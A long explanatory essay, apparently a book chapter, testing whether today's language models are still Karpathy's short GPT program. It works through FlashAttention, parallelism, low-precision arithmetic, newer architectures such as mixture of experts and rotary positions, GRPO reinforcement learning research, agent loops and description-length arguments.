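FlashAttention works through the keys and values in blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a total over all positions, and the program doesn't know that total until it has seen the last block. It gets around this by keeping three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far, $m$; the sum of the exponentials, $\ell$; and the weighted sum of the values, $o$. When a position with score $s$ and value $v$ arrives, the program sets $m' = \max(m,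 s)$ and updates

$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\ell + e^{s-m'} \qquad o \leftarrow e^{m-m'}o + e^{s-m'}v$$

It then replaces $m$ with $m'$. After the last position, the answer is $o/\ell$. The subtracted maximum appears in both sums, so it cancels out. Subtracting it keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to represent.

The "emma" example from the previous section had scaled scores of 0, 2 and 1 and first value entries of 0, 3 and 0. After the boundary token, $\ell = 1$ and $o = 0$. The "e" raises the maximum from 0 to 2, so the program multiplies the old sums by $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, then adds 1 to $\ell$ and 3 to $o$, which gives $\ell = 1.135$ and $o = 3$. The "m" adds $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ to $\ell$ and nothing to $o$. The result is $3/1.503 \approx 2.00$, the same as before.

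FlashAttention doesn't store the scores, so it recomputes them to calculate gradients. This takes more arithmetic but less time overall, because it moves less data to and from memory. The method is mathematically equivalent to the short version, but the last digits can differ because computers round after each addition and the additions happen in a different order.

Karpathy checks llm.c for this kind of agreement by comparing the network's outputs and loss with PyTorch's, then running ten training steps and comparing the losses again. Ten steps can't rule out a slow drift over a long run, but the test would probably reveal a wrong formula.

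### Splitting a model over many chips

Karpathy's file keeps four numbers for each weight: its value, its gradient and Adam's two averages. At four bytes per number, GPT-3 would need 2,800 gigabytes for these alone. That would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

One way to share the work is to give each chip different texts. The chips calculate gradients separately and then average them. This is exact, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

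$$\nabla\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L_i\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla L_i$$

nanochat gives practically the same results on one GPU as on eight, and takes eight times as long.

Giving each chip a full copy of the network doesn't help with memory, so larger systems also divide the network. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds part of every weight matrix, computes part of the output and exchanges it with the others. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next chip. NVIDIA's library supports both, and can also divide a long text by position. If all the chips wait for each other before changing any weights, these methods do the same calculation as a single enormous chip, apart from rounding. Some systems avoid the wait by letting chips use slightly outdated weights, which makes the result approximate.

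A less obvious change is the batch size, which "just efficiency" doesn't quite describe. Karpathy's program adjusts its weights after every name, while production systems adjust theirs once per batch of perhaps millions of tokens, partly to keep thousands of chips busy. Splitting a given batch across chips leaves the mathematical result unchanged. With a bigger batch, however, the network takes fewer steps, each based on a better estimate of the gradient, and ends up with different weights.

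All this also leaves more room for bugs. *Megaton-LM Training Large Models Practical Guide 0* (2025) says that pre-training code is not especially difficult, but that a small mistake in it can waste an entire run.

### Arithmetic with fewer digits

Chips multiply faster when each number takes fewer bits. Ordinary Python uses 64 bits per number, older neural-network code mostly used 32, and current systems do much of their work in 16 or 8. Using fewer bits is an approximation, unlike the exact methods above, and it can make training fail.

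A common 16-bit number format, bfloat16, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. If training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1 a thousand times, the weight should reach 2. In bfloat16, each addition rounds back to 1, so the weight never changes. nanochat therefore stores most of its weights in 32 bits, where small changes can accumulate, and converts them to bfloat16 only for the multiplications.

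The other common 16-bit format, float16, has finer steps but a narrower range. Its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero and doesn't change the weight. Programs usually avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large number such as 1,024, which scales up every gradient equally, then dividing the gradients by the same number before updating the weights. But if the multiplier is too large, other gradients exceed the format's maximum of 65,504 and become infinite. nanochat turns this scaling on automatically for float16 training.

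The short program includes none of these precautions because it doesn't need them. They don't change what the network is supposed to compute, and a successful low-precision run usually produces a model about as good as a slower, higher-precision run would have. But an engineer who knew only the 200 lines could write a faithful 16-bit version and find that it learned nothing.

### What a line count measures

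Line count is a crude measure even for programs that do exactly the same thing. Four implementations of GPT-2, for example, range from 60 lines to about 300. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) runs OpenAI's GPT-2 weights using a Python library for matrix arithmetic. Diehl's *GPT-2 in One Function* takes 70 lines, not counting blank ones. Keydana's *GPT-2 from scratch with torch* (2023), written in R, takes just under 250. *minGPT*, a predecessor of nanoGPT, has about 300, and Karpathy attributes most of its complexity to processing many texts and positions at once.

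Compressed size is a better measure. A compression program replaces repeated text with short references, so long variable names and indentation add very little. The choice of language still matters, but only up to a point. If $K_A(x)$ is the length of the shortest program in language $A$ that produces $x$, then for any two general-purpose languages

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$, and doesn't depend on $x$. For programs of a few kilobytes $c$ can be larger than the program, so there is no point arguing over whether the transformer takes three kilobytes or five.

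The program can also be compared with the trained weights in bytes. nanochat's 333,989 characters would probably compress to around 100 kilobytes. At nanochat's average of 40 characters a line, OpenNN's larger count for PyTorch comes to about 37 megabytes uncompressed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up 800 gigabytes, over twenty thousand times as much as PyTorch. Claim A, that the program is short, still holds even if we count PyTorch's compiled code as part of the program.

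### Settings that took years to find

A more serious objection is that the line count leaves out knowledge that never appears as code. Karpathy's file sets the learning rate to 0.01 and one of Adam's constants to 0.85, but it doesn't show which other values he tried or how badly they did. For large models, he writes, the right settings depend on the size of the network, the size of the batch and the mix of data, and a mistake can waste millions of dollars. Teams run many smaller experiments before a full run. They mostly learn what doesn't work, and the final code doesn't record it.

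The reply is that the findings are short even when the search for them was long. Suppose a team has six settings to choose, with ten plausible values for each. Trying every combination would take a million training runs, but recording the best one takes only 20 bits, less than it takes to store three letters of ordinary text.

nanochat is a good example. Its user chooses the number of layers, and the code works out the width, the number of heads, the learning rate and the length of training from that. Karpathy also keeps a public record of how quickly it can match the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Between January and March 2026, the time on eight H100s fell from 3.04 hours to 2.02. Raising the batch to a million tokens saved about nine minutes. The biggest saving, about 44 minutes, came from switching to a different collection of training text. The guide to the record, *Leaderboard*,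 is 198 lines long. It puts OpenAI's original 2019 run at a week on 32 of Google's chips and about $43,000, against roughly $48 for nanochat today, although much of that difference is due to better hardware.

The reply works as a defence of claim A, but it is weaker as support for claim C, that scaling further with minor changes would reach human level. Karpathy designed nanochat for budgets under $1,000, and its formulas may not hold for a network thousands of times larger. Each record-size run needs settings that nobody has tried at that size. If small experiments predict those settings poorly, the only other way to find them is to pay for large experiments.

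Claim D, that some short program would be enough, has a similar problem. The transformer fits in fifty lines of pseudocode and researchers already had the attention mechanism, but nobody wrote the transformer down before 2017. If a short program for human-level intelligence exists, we can't tell from its length how long people will take to find it.

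## Are today's strongest models still this program?

Karpathy's file follows GPT-2, a design from 2019, and developers have since replaced most of GPT-2's parts. Karpathy lists several replacements and writes that none of them "alter the core algorithm". Readers can check this claim against the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights and long technical reports. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's main 2026 models are still transformers, but their attention, per-position network, residual connections and optimizer all differ from GPT-2's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that changes more.

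### Positions as rotations

GPT-2's position table has a fixed number of rows, so the network can't handle a text with more tokens than rows. It also has to learn separately that positions 5 and 3 are two apart and that positions 105 and 103 are too.

Most newer models drop the table and use rotary position embeddings. The program splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to its position in the text. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. For a pair with speed $\theta$, a query $q$ at position $s$ and a key $k$ at position $t$,

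$$(R_{s\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{t\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(t-s)\theta}\,k$$

where $R_a$ is a rotation by the angle $a$. Only the distance $t-s$ appears on the right. Suppose $q$ and $k$ are both $(1, 0)$ and the speed is 30 degrees per position. At positions 5 and 3 the two points end up 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5, and positions 105 and 103 give the same result.

DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 entries of each query and key, so the other entries can match content at any distance.

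### Shorter lists of keys and values

A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, because it uses them to compute each new token. A network of GPT-3's shape stores about 2.4 million numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a million-token text would take 4.7 terabytes.

Grouped-query attention shortens the list of stored keys and values by making several heads share one set. If GPT-3's 96 heads shared eight sets, the list would be a twelfth as long. Latent attention, which DeepSeek used in earlier models, stores a shorter list of numbers for each token and recovers the keys and values from it with another matrix.

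In some layers, DeepSeek-V4 also merges the entries for each run of neighbouring tokens into one weighted average. A small scoring step then picks the merged entries that best match the current query, and attention uses only those. Other layers merge much longer runs and attend to all the merged entries. Every layer also keeps unmerged entries for the most recent tokens, which usually matter most. At a million tokens, the stored list is about 2% of the size that a common grouped design would need. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares lists between layers and stores most of the numbers in four bits each. The part of its list that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens.

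Unlike FlashAttention, which computes ordinary attention faster, compressed attention changes the computation by merging several tokens into one entry. The merged entry has less detail than the tokens it replaces, so the network may be unable to recover the exact wording of a distant sentence.

### Gates and experts

Instead of replacing negative numbers with zero in the per-position network, newer models mostly use a gated unit:

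$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\big(\text{silu}(W_1x)\odot W_3x\big) \qquad \text{silu}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. One matrix produces candidate numbers and another produces the gates that scale them up or down. Having three matrices instead of two increases the number of weights, so designers usually narrow the middle stage from $4d$ to about $\tfrac{8}{3}d$, which brings the total back to $8d^2$.

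A mixture of experts is a bigger change. It replaces the single per-position network with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token:

$$\text{output} = \text{MLP}_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i\,\text{MLP}_i(x)$$

The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into the weights $g_i$. DeepSeek's networks also have a shared expert that every token uses. This design lets a network have many weights without using them all for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3% of its weights for any one token, so each token takes roughly a thirty-third of the compute it would in a plain network with the same number of weights.

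If a few experts improve early in training, the router can keep choosing them, and the others learn nothing. To prevent this, DeepSeek's models add a correction to each expert's score. After each training step, the program raises the correction for experts that received too few tokens and lowers it for those that received too many. The correction affects which experts the router picks but not the weights $g_i$. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 uses a fixed formula to pick experts from the token's number, rather than learning the choice.

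### Residual connections and the optimizer

DeepSeek-V4 carries several lists of numbers side by side for each position, where Karpathy's network carries one. If $X$ holds these lists as rows, each step is

$$X \leftarrow BX + C\,f(AX)$$

where $A$ determines the mixture that the step reads, $C$ spreads its output over the lists, and $B$ mixes the lists with each other. With one list and $A$, $B$ and $C$ all equal to 1, this is Karpathy's $x \leftarrow x + f(x)$. An unrestricted $B$ makes training unstable. If each of forty layers amplified the numbers by 10%, the total amplification would be 45-fold. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring the entries of $B$ to be nonnegative and every row and column to add up to 1, so that mixing can only average.

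The company also replaces Adam with an optimizer called Muon for most of the weights. Where Adam treats each weight separately, Muon takes the accumulated gradients for a whole matrix and evens out their strength in different directions, so that a few dominant directions don't take over the update. It does this by repeating a formula, which in its last two rounds is

$$M \leftarrow 2M - 1.5\,MM^TM + 0.5\,(MM^T)^2M$$

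If $M$ stretches some direction by a factor of 0.9, one round changes the factor to $2(0.9)-1.5(0.9)^3+0.5(0.9)^5 \approx 1.002$.

### Layers without softmax

Some developers have gone further and replaced most of the attention layers. Without softmax, attention would just be a sum of values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query, and the program could do the sum in a different order:

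$$\sum_t v_t\,(k_t\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_t v_t k_t^T\Big)q$$

The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the program can keep one running matrix $S$, add $vk^T$ to it for each new token, and discard the keys and values. This is called linear attention because the compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in ordinary attention.

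The drawback is that $S$ has a fixed size. For a head with 128 entries, it holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens, even if the text has a million tokens. Newer versions first subtract what $S$ already returns for the new key, so that new information replaces old information instead of being added to it. Hybrids keep ordinary attention in some layers for exact recall. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, uses linear attention in three out of four layers.

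A layer that keeps a running matrix stores the kind of summary that recurrent networks keep, so a model made only of such layers would no longer be a transformer in the usual sense.

### How much code this adds

The line counts below are rough estimates for code in the plain, slow style of Karpathy's file.

| Part of GPT-2 | Newer version | Purpose | Extra lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position table | rotary positions | relative distance, longer texts | 10 |
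| Separate keys and values for each head | grouped heads | less memory | 2 |
| Attention to every earlier token | compressed, selective attention | long texts | 50 |
| Attention in every layer | linear attention in most layers | fixed memory | 15 |
| Simple per-position network | gated unit | better predictions for the same compute | 3 |
| One per-position network per layer | mixture of experts | more weights for the same compute | 20 |
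| Plain additions | several mixed lists | capacity, stability | 25 |
| Adam | Muon | faster, steadier training | 20 |

Together, these additions would lengthen the program from 200 lines to about 350, though no single model needs all of them. Versions written to run fast are far longer. DeepSeek, for example, wrote its own GPU code because its design would otherwise be split into hundreds of small operations.

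It is harder to say how much the changes help. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, before post-training, matches V4-Pro with a third of the weights. But DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, compared with 33 trillion for V4-Pro, and attributes part of the result to better data.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details about the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how many of these changes they use or whether they use others that nobody has described. Documented transformers perform fairly close to these models, which is indirect evidence that the architectures are similar. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests. But DeepSeek ran that comparison itself, and a similar score doesn't show that the closed models are built the same way.

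### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The changes to training matter more for the short-program argument. Training on chosen conversations requires no change to Karpathy's file except different documents. Reinforcement learning needs new code. Its most influential recent form, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests.

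The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

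$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$, so the right answer gets $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$.

| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
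|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

The program then raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the others. Leaving out some safeguards, the loss for a group of $G$ answers is

$$L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\ln p(y_{i,t}\mid \text{problem},\,y_{i,1},\ldots,y_{i,t-1})$$

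where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$ and $n_i$ is the answer's length. The inner part is Karpathy's loss for a name. Pre-training treats every document as if it had an advantage of 1, while reinforcement learning uses documents that the model wrote and multiplies each one's loss by its advantage. The main safeguard limits how far a token's probability can move before the model writes new answers.

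Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a right answer also reinforces any mistakes made along the way. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) showed how much this method could achieve with very little else. DeepSeek started from a pre-trained network with 671 billion weights and applied GRPO without first training it on examples of worked reasoning. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the rewards checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format, but did not score the reasoning.

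DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. During training, the model's score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought also got much longer during training, and it began to recheck its steps.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. That share has probably grown, because OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

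### A curve with a ceiling

Developers plan pre-training runs with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict the loss from the amount of compute and data. Khatri and colleagues looked for an equivalent for reinforcement learning. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights learning mathematics, and measured the share of answers that were right on 1,000 problems they had held out of training. Their formula is

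$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting score, $C$ is the compute spent, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that gets halfway there, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. For their best recipe $B$ was about 2. In that case, doubling the compute from the halfway point gives 80% of the possible gain, doubling again gives 94%, and the next doubling adds only about four more percentage points.

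"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run and closely predicted the second half. Its recipe combined existing methods and had an estimated ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the four published recipes it was compared with.

The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. Longer answers and bigger batches raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Arithmetic precision also changed how good the model could get, though it sounds like part of what Karpathy calls "just efficiency". In an early version of the recipe, computing the network's final scores in 32 bits raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that wrote the answers and the software that trained on them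 had been giving slightly different probabilities. In the finished recipe, the fix made little difference to the smaller model.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He says that reinforcement learning scales as pre-training did, with performance on a wide variety of tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Both accounts can be right, because the middle of Khatri's curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. They differ only on what happens later. Khatri's curve would flatten for any fixed set of problems, but Amodei expects developers to keep adding new kinds of problems.

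### New abilities or better aim?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, then pre-training sets the limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that this was the case, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably fail on one attempt, but has a $1-0.98^{128}\approx92\%$ chance of at least one success in 128.

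Models trained by reinforcement learning beat the base models they had started from when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version. Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved from another test. For 24 of them, at least one chain of thought was sound. They concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning.

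Two later works reach the same conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's one-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its 64-attempt score from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, as the AIME does, that drop is one problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output probabilities without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

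*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains the pattern by the row of zeros in the table of advantages. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so the model almost never learns from the hardest problems. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, Cai, Fang and colleagues gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability. This raised the average 256-attempt score by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The result shows that the limit can move, but a teacher supplied the missing steps, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

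The clearest counterexample is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). A small model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers evidence from inside the network, where 13 patterns of activity related to reasoning were essentially absent early in training and clearly present at the end.

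Results on tasks with many steps also support the optimists. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 out of 100 within 64 attempts and the base model solved 77. The trained model gained five questions that the base model had missed and lost one that it had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in five. On questions that needed two independent searches, the trained model also gained five and lost one. Pooling the two sets lowers that chance to about one in 25, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. On mathematics, which the training didn't cover, the two models tied.

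*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained models stayed ahead on four interactive benchmarks however many attempts each model got, though the lead shrank or vanished when each attempt was limited to a few steps. The trained model's individual steps were no better. From identical starting points, it chose the better action only 46.8% of the time on a coding task and 42.8% on a navigation game. But when the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better next action about two thirds of the time.

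Their analysis of probabilities suggests that adding abilities and selecting existing ones are not entirely separate. Each action the trained model took was fairly likely under the base model, but its successful runs as a whole were vastly more likely under the trained model. Suppose a task takes 50 correct steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the task about 8% of the time. Training has only selected steps the base model already took, but the base model would not have finished the task in any realistic number of attempts.

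Yue's result mostly holds up on short problems, but on long ones reliability alone can amount to a new ability. None of these experiments used models or training runs as large as those of leading developers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly holds that reinforcement learning may combine skills from pre-training, but that whether it can create entirely new ones remains unclear.

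### A loop around the model

Much of the practical use of today's models comes from another short program, the agent loop. The model receives a task and writes a command. A script runs the command, adds the output to the model's input, and calls the model again, until the model writes that the task is finished. To fix a bug, for example, the model might list the files, open one, edit a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

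mini-swe-agent, from the researchers behind the SWE-bench coding benchmark, shows how little code this takes. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, plus some code to connect it to a model and a computer. The model gets no special tools, only the ordinary command line. The makers report that, with a strong model, it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

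That benchmark is flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, though the share in the full set is probably lower. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so the 74% score is hard to interpret. Still, a loop of about 100 lines can clearly turn a text predictor into something that edits and tests software.

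### Variations and new ingredients

Rotary positions, grouped heads, gated units, experts, mixed residual lists and Muon are variations on the short program. Each one replaces something that Karpathy's file already has, and someone who understands the file could learn any of them in an afternoon. Compressed attention is a larger variation. Linear attention layers are a borderline case because they bring back the running summary that the transformer was designed to do without.

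Reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds a new source of information, even though GRPO might take only forty lines and its code is close to the pre-training code. Pre-training learns from text that people wrote, while reinforcement learning also learns from whether the model's own attempts worked. That requires problems, answer keys, tests and computers to run them on, none of which are in the line count. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash's post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes were in its data pipeline, which generates tasks and practice environments automatically. The agent loop is also trivial to code, but it gives the model access to compilers, search engines and files.

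Claim A, that the program is short, still holds, because a slow version of everything described here would fit in about 500 lines. Claim B, that scaling the program produced present abilities, needs amending. The network has changed only moderately since GPT-2, but the best systems also learned from millions of scored attempts at tasks, which scaling up GPT-2's training on human text would not have supplied.

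## If the program is so short, where does the ability come from?

A large language model gets its knowledge of French and chemistry, and its examples of careful argument, from text that people wrote, not from its training code. So a natural objection to the short-program view is that the complexity has only moved from the code into the data. Description length, the number of bits needed to specify something exactly, is one way to check how far this is right.

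### How much it takes to specify the weights

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string of bits $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than a list of the results. The conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$ as input. No general method can calculate $K(x)$, but the length of any program that prints $x$ is an upper limit on it.

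A training program prints weights, so it gives an upper limit for them. Training uses random numbers, but a computer generates these from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. (The seed in *microgpt.py* is 42.) The weights $W$ therefore follow from the program $P$, the seed $s$ and the data $D$:

$$K(W) \le |P| + |s| + K(D) + c \qquad\qquad K(W \mid D) \le |P| + |s| + c$$

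Here $|P|$ and $|s|$ are lengths in bits, and the constant $c$ covers the few instructions that join the parts together.

In Karpathy's example, the 4,192 weights take up about 33 kilobytes at Python's eight bytes each. The file is about ten kilobytes and the 1,000 names it trains on are about seven. So 17 kilobytes of code and text determine 33 kilobytes of weights, down to the last digit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-trained weights would fill hundreds of gigabytes, but anyone who already had its training text would need only the training code and a seed to specify them. (On thousands of chips, an exact rerun also requires fixing the order of the additions, because rounding depends on it.)

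The first inequality makes the objection precise. If the weights hold a gigabyte of information in Kolmogorov's sense and the program is only a few kilobytes, nearly all of that information must come from the data.

### Sending a text without sending the weights

A network's predictions give an estimate of how much information a text contains, because arithmetic coding can turn any method of prediction into a method of compression. Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual next token, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The compressed file is a binary fraction inside the final interval. If a text had three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the final interval would have a width of 1/16, and it would take about four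 bits to specify a number in it.

A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, which is its loss divided by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A model with a lower loss on a text can compress it into fewer bits (*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, 2024).

The receiver needs the same probabilities to decode the file, which would seem to require the weights. Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", avoids this. The sender and the receiver run the same training program with the same seed, so they start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first name using that network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on the name and again have identical networks, which are now slightly better. The second name costs a little less, and so on. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and also the trained weights, which nobody sent.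 The total cost is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_t -\log_2 p_t(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_t$ is the network's prediction at that point in training. On a graph, this is the area under the training loss curve. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that adding the length of the learning program gives an upper limit on $K(D)$.

The full names file has about 228,000 symbols, counting one boundary token per name.

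| Method | Bits per symbol | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, one byte per symbol | 8 | 228 kB |
| All 27 symbols equally likely | $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ | 136 kB |
| Prequential, assumed average loss of 2.5 | $2.5/0.693 \approx 3.61$ | 103 kB |

The compressed program adds a few kilobytes, bringing the total to perhaps 107 kilobytes. The loss of 2.5 is only illustrative, since Karpathy's published run stops after 1,000 names. A different learner would also give a different total, which is why *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes prequential length as the information content of a data set relative to a learning algorithm.

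The same calculation for GPT-3, with an assumed average loss of 2 over its 300 billion tokens, gives about 108 gigabytes. Its weights fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a message less than a third their size would deliver both the weights and the entire training text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on far more text per weight, and the same assumption gives about 12 terabytes, about fifteen times the size of its weights. Most of that would encode the exact wording of the text, much of which the network doesn't retain.

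### What researchers measured

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, tested prequential coding on image labels. The sender and the receiver both have the pictures, so the sender transmits only the labels. For 60,000 handwritten digits, this takes 199 kilobits if all ten labels are treated as equally likely. Prequential coding needed 4.10 kilobits, about 2% as much. For 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, it reduced the total from 166 kilobits to 45.3. Sending the trained weights first, at 32 bits each, would have taken more than 8,600 kilobits for the digits and 428,000 for the photographs, far more than sending the labels without a model.

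In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used trained models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, pieces of photographs and recorded speech. One of the models was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
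|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (general purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla trained on text, yet it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) But its weights take up 140 gigabytes, far too much for compressing a one-gigabyte file. Its result on text is probably also too favourable, because its training data included Wikipedia. The small transformer had some advantage too, having trained on the first tenth of the test text, but it beat gzip and LZMA2 even with its weights counted. Delétang and colleagues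 note that prequential coding would count the training script instead of the weights, but the sender and receiver would both have to train the model, which took too much computation for models of Chinchilla's size.

Neither experiment separates the information in the trained model from the information that is only in the data. A common rule of thumb is to take the prequential length and subtract the length of the same data encoded with the final weights. If the final network in the names example averaged a loss of 2.3 over the whole list, the difference of 0.2 per symbol would come to about 8 kilobytes, so 8 of the 103 kilobytes would describe the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a version of this rule. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this difference in length is on average an upper limit on the description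 length of the weights. In their tests on photographs, it also had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse a network did on new images than on its training images. The proof doesn't obviously apply to large language models, which fit their training text far from perfectly.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter code for language models by not sending the exact training text. A "student" network generates samples, and a "teacher" network trained on real text selects which ones the student trains on. The receiver can generate the same samples from a shared seed, so the message only has to record which ones to keep.

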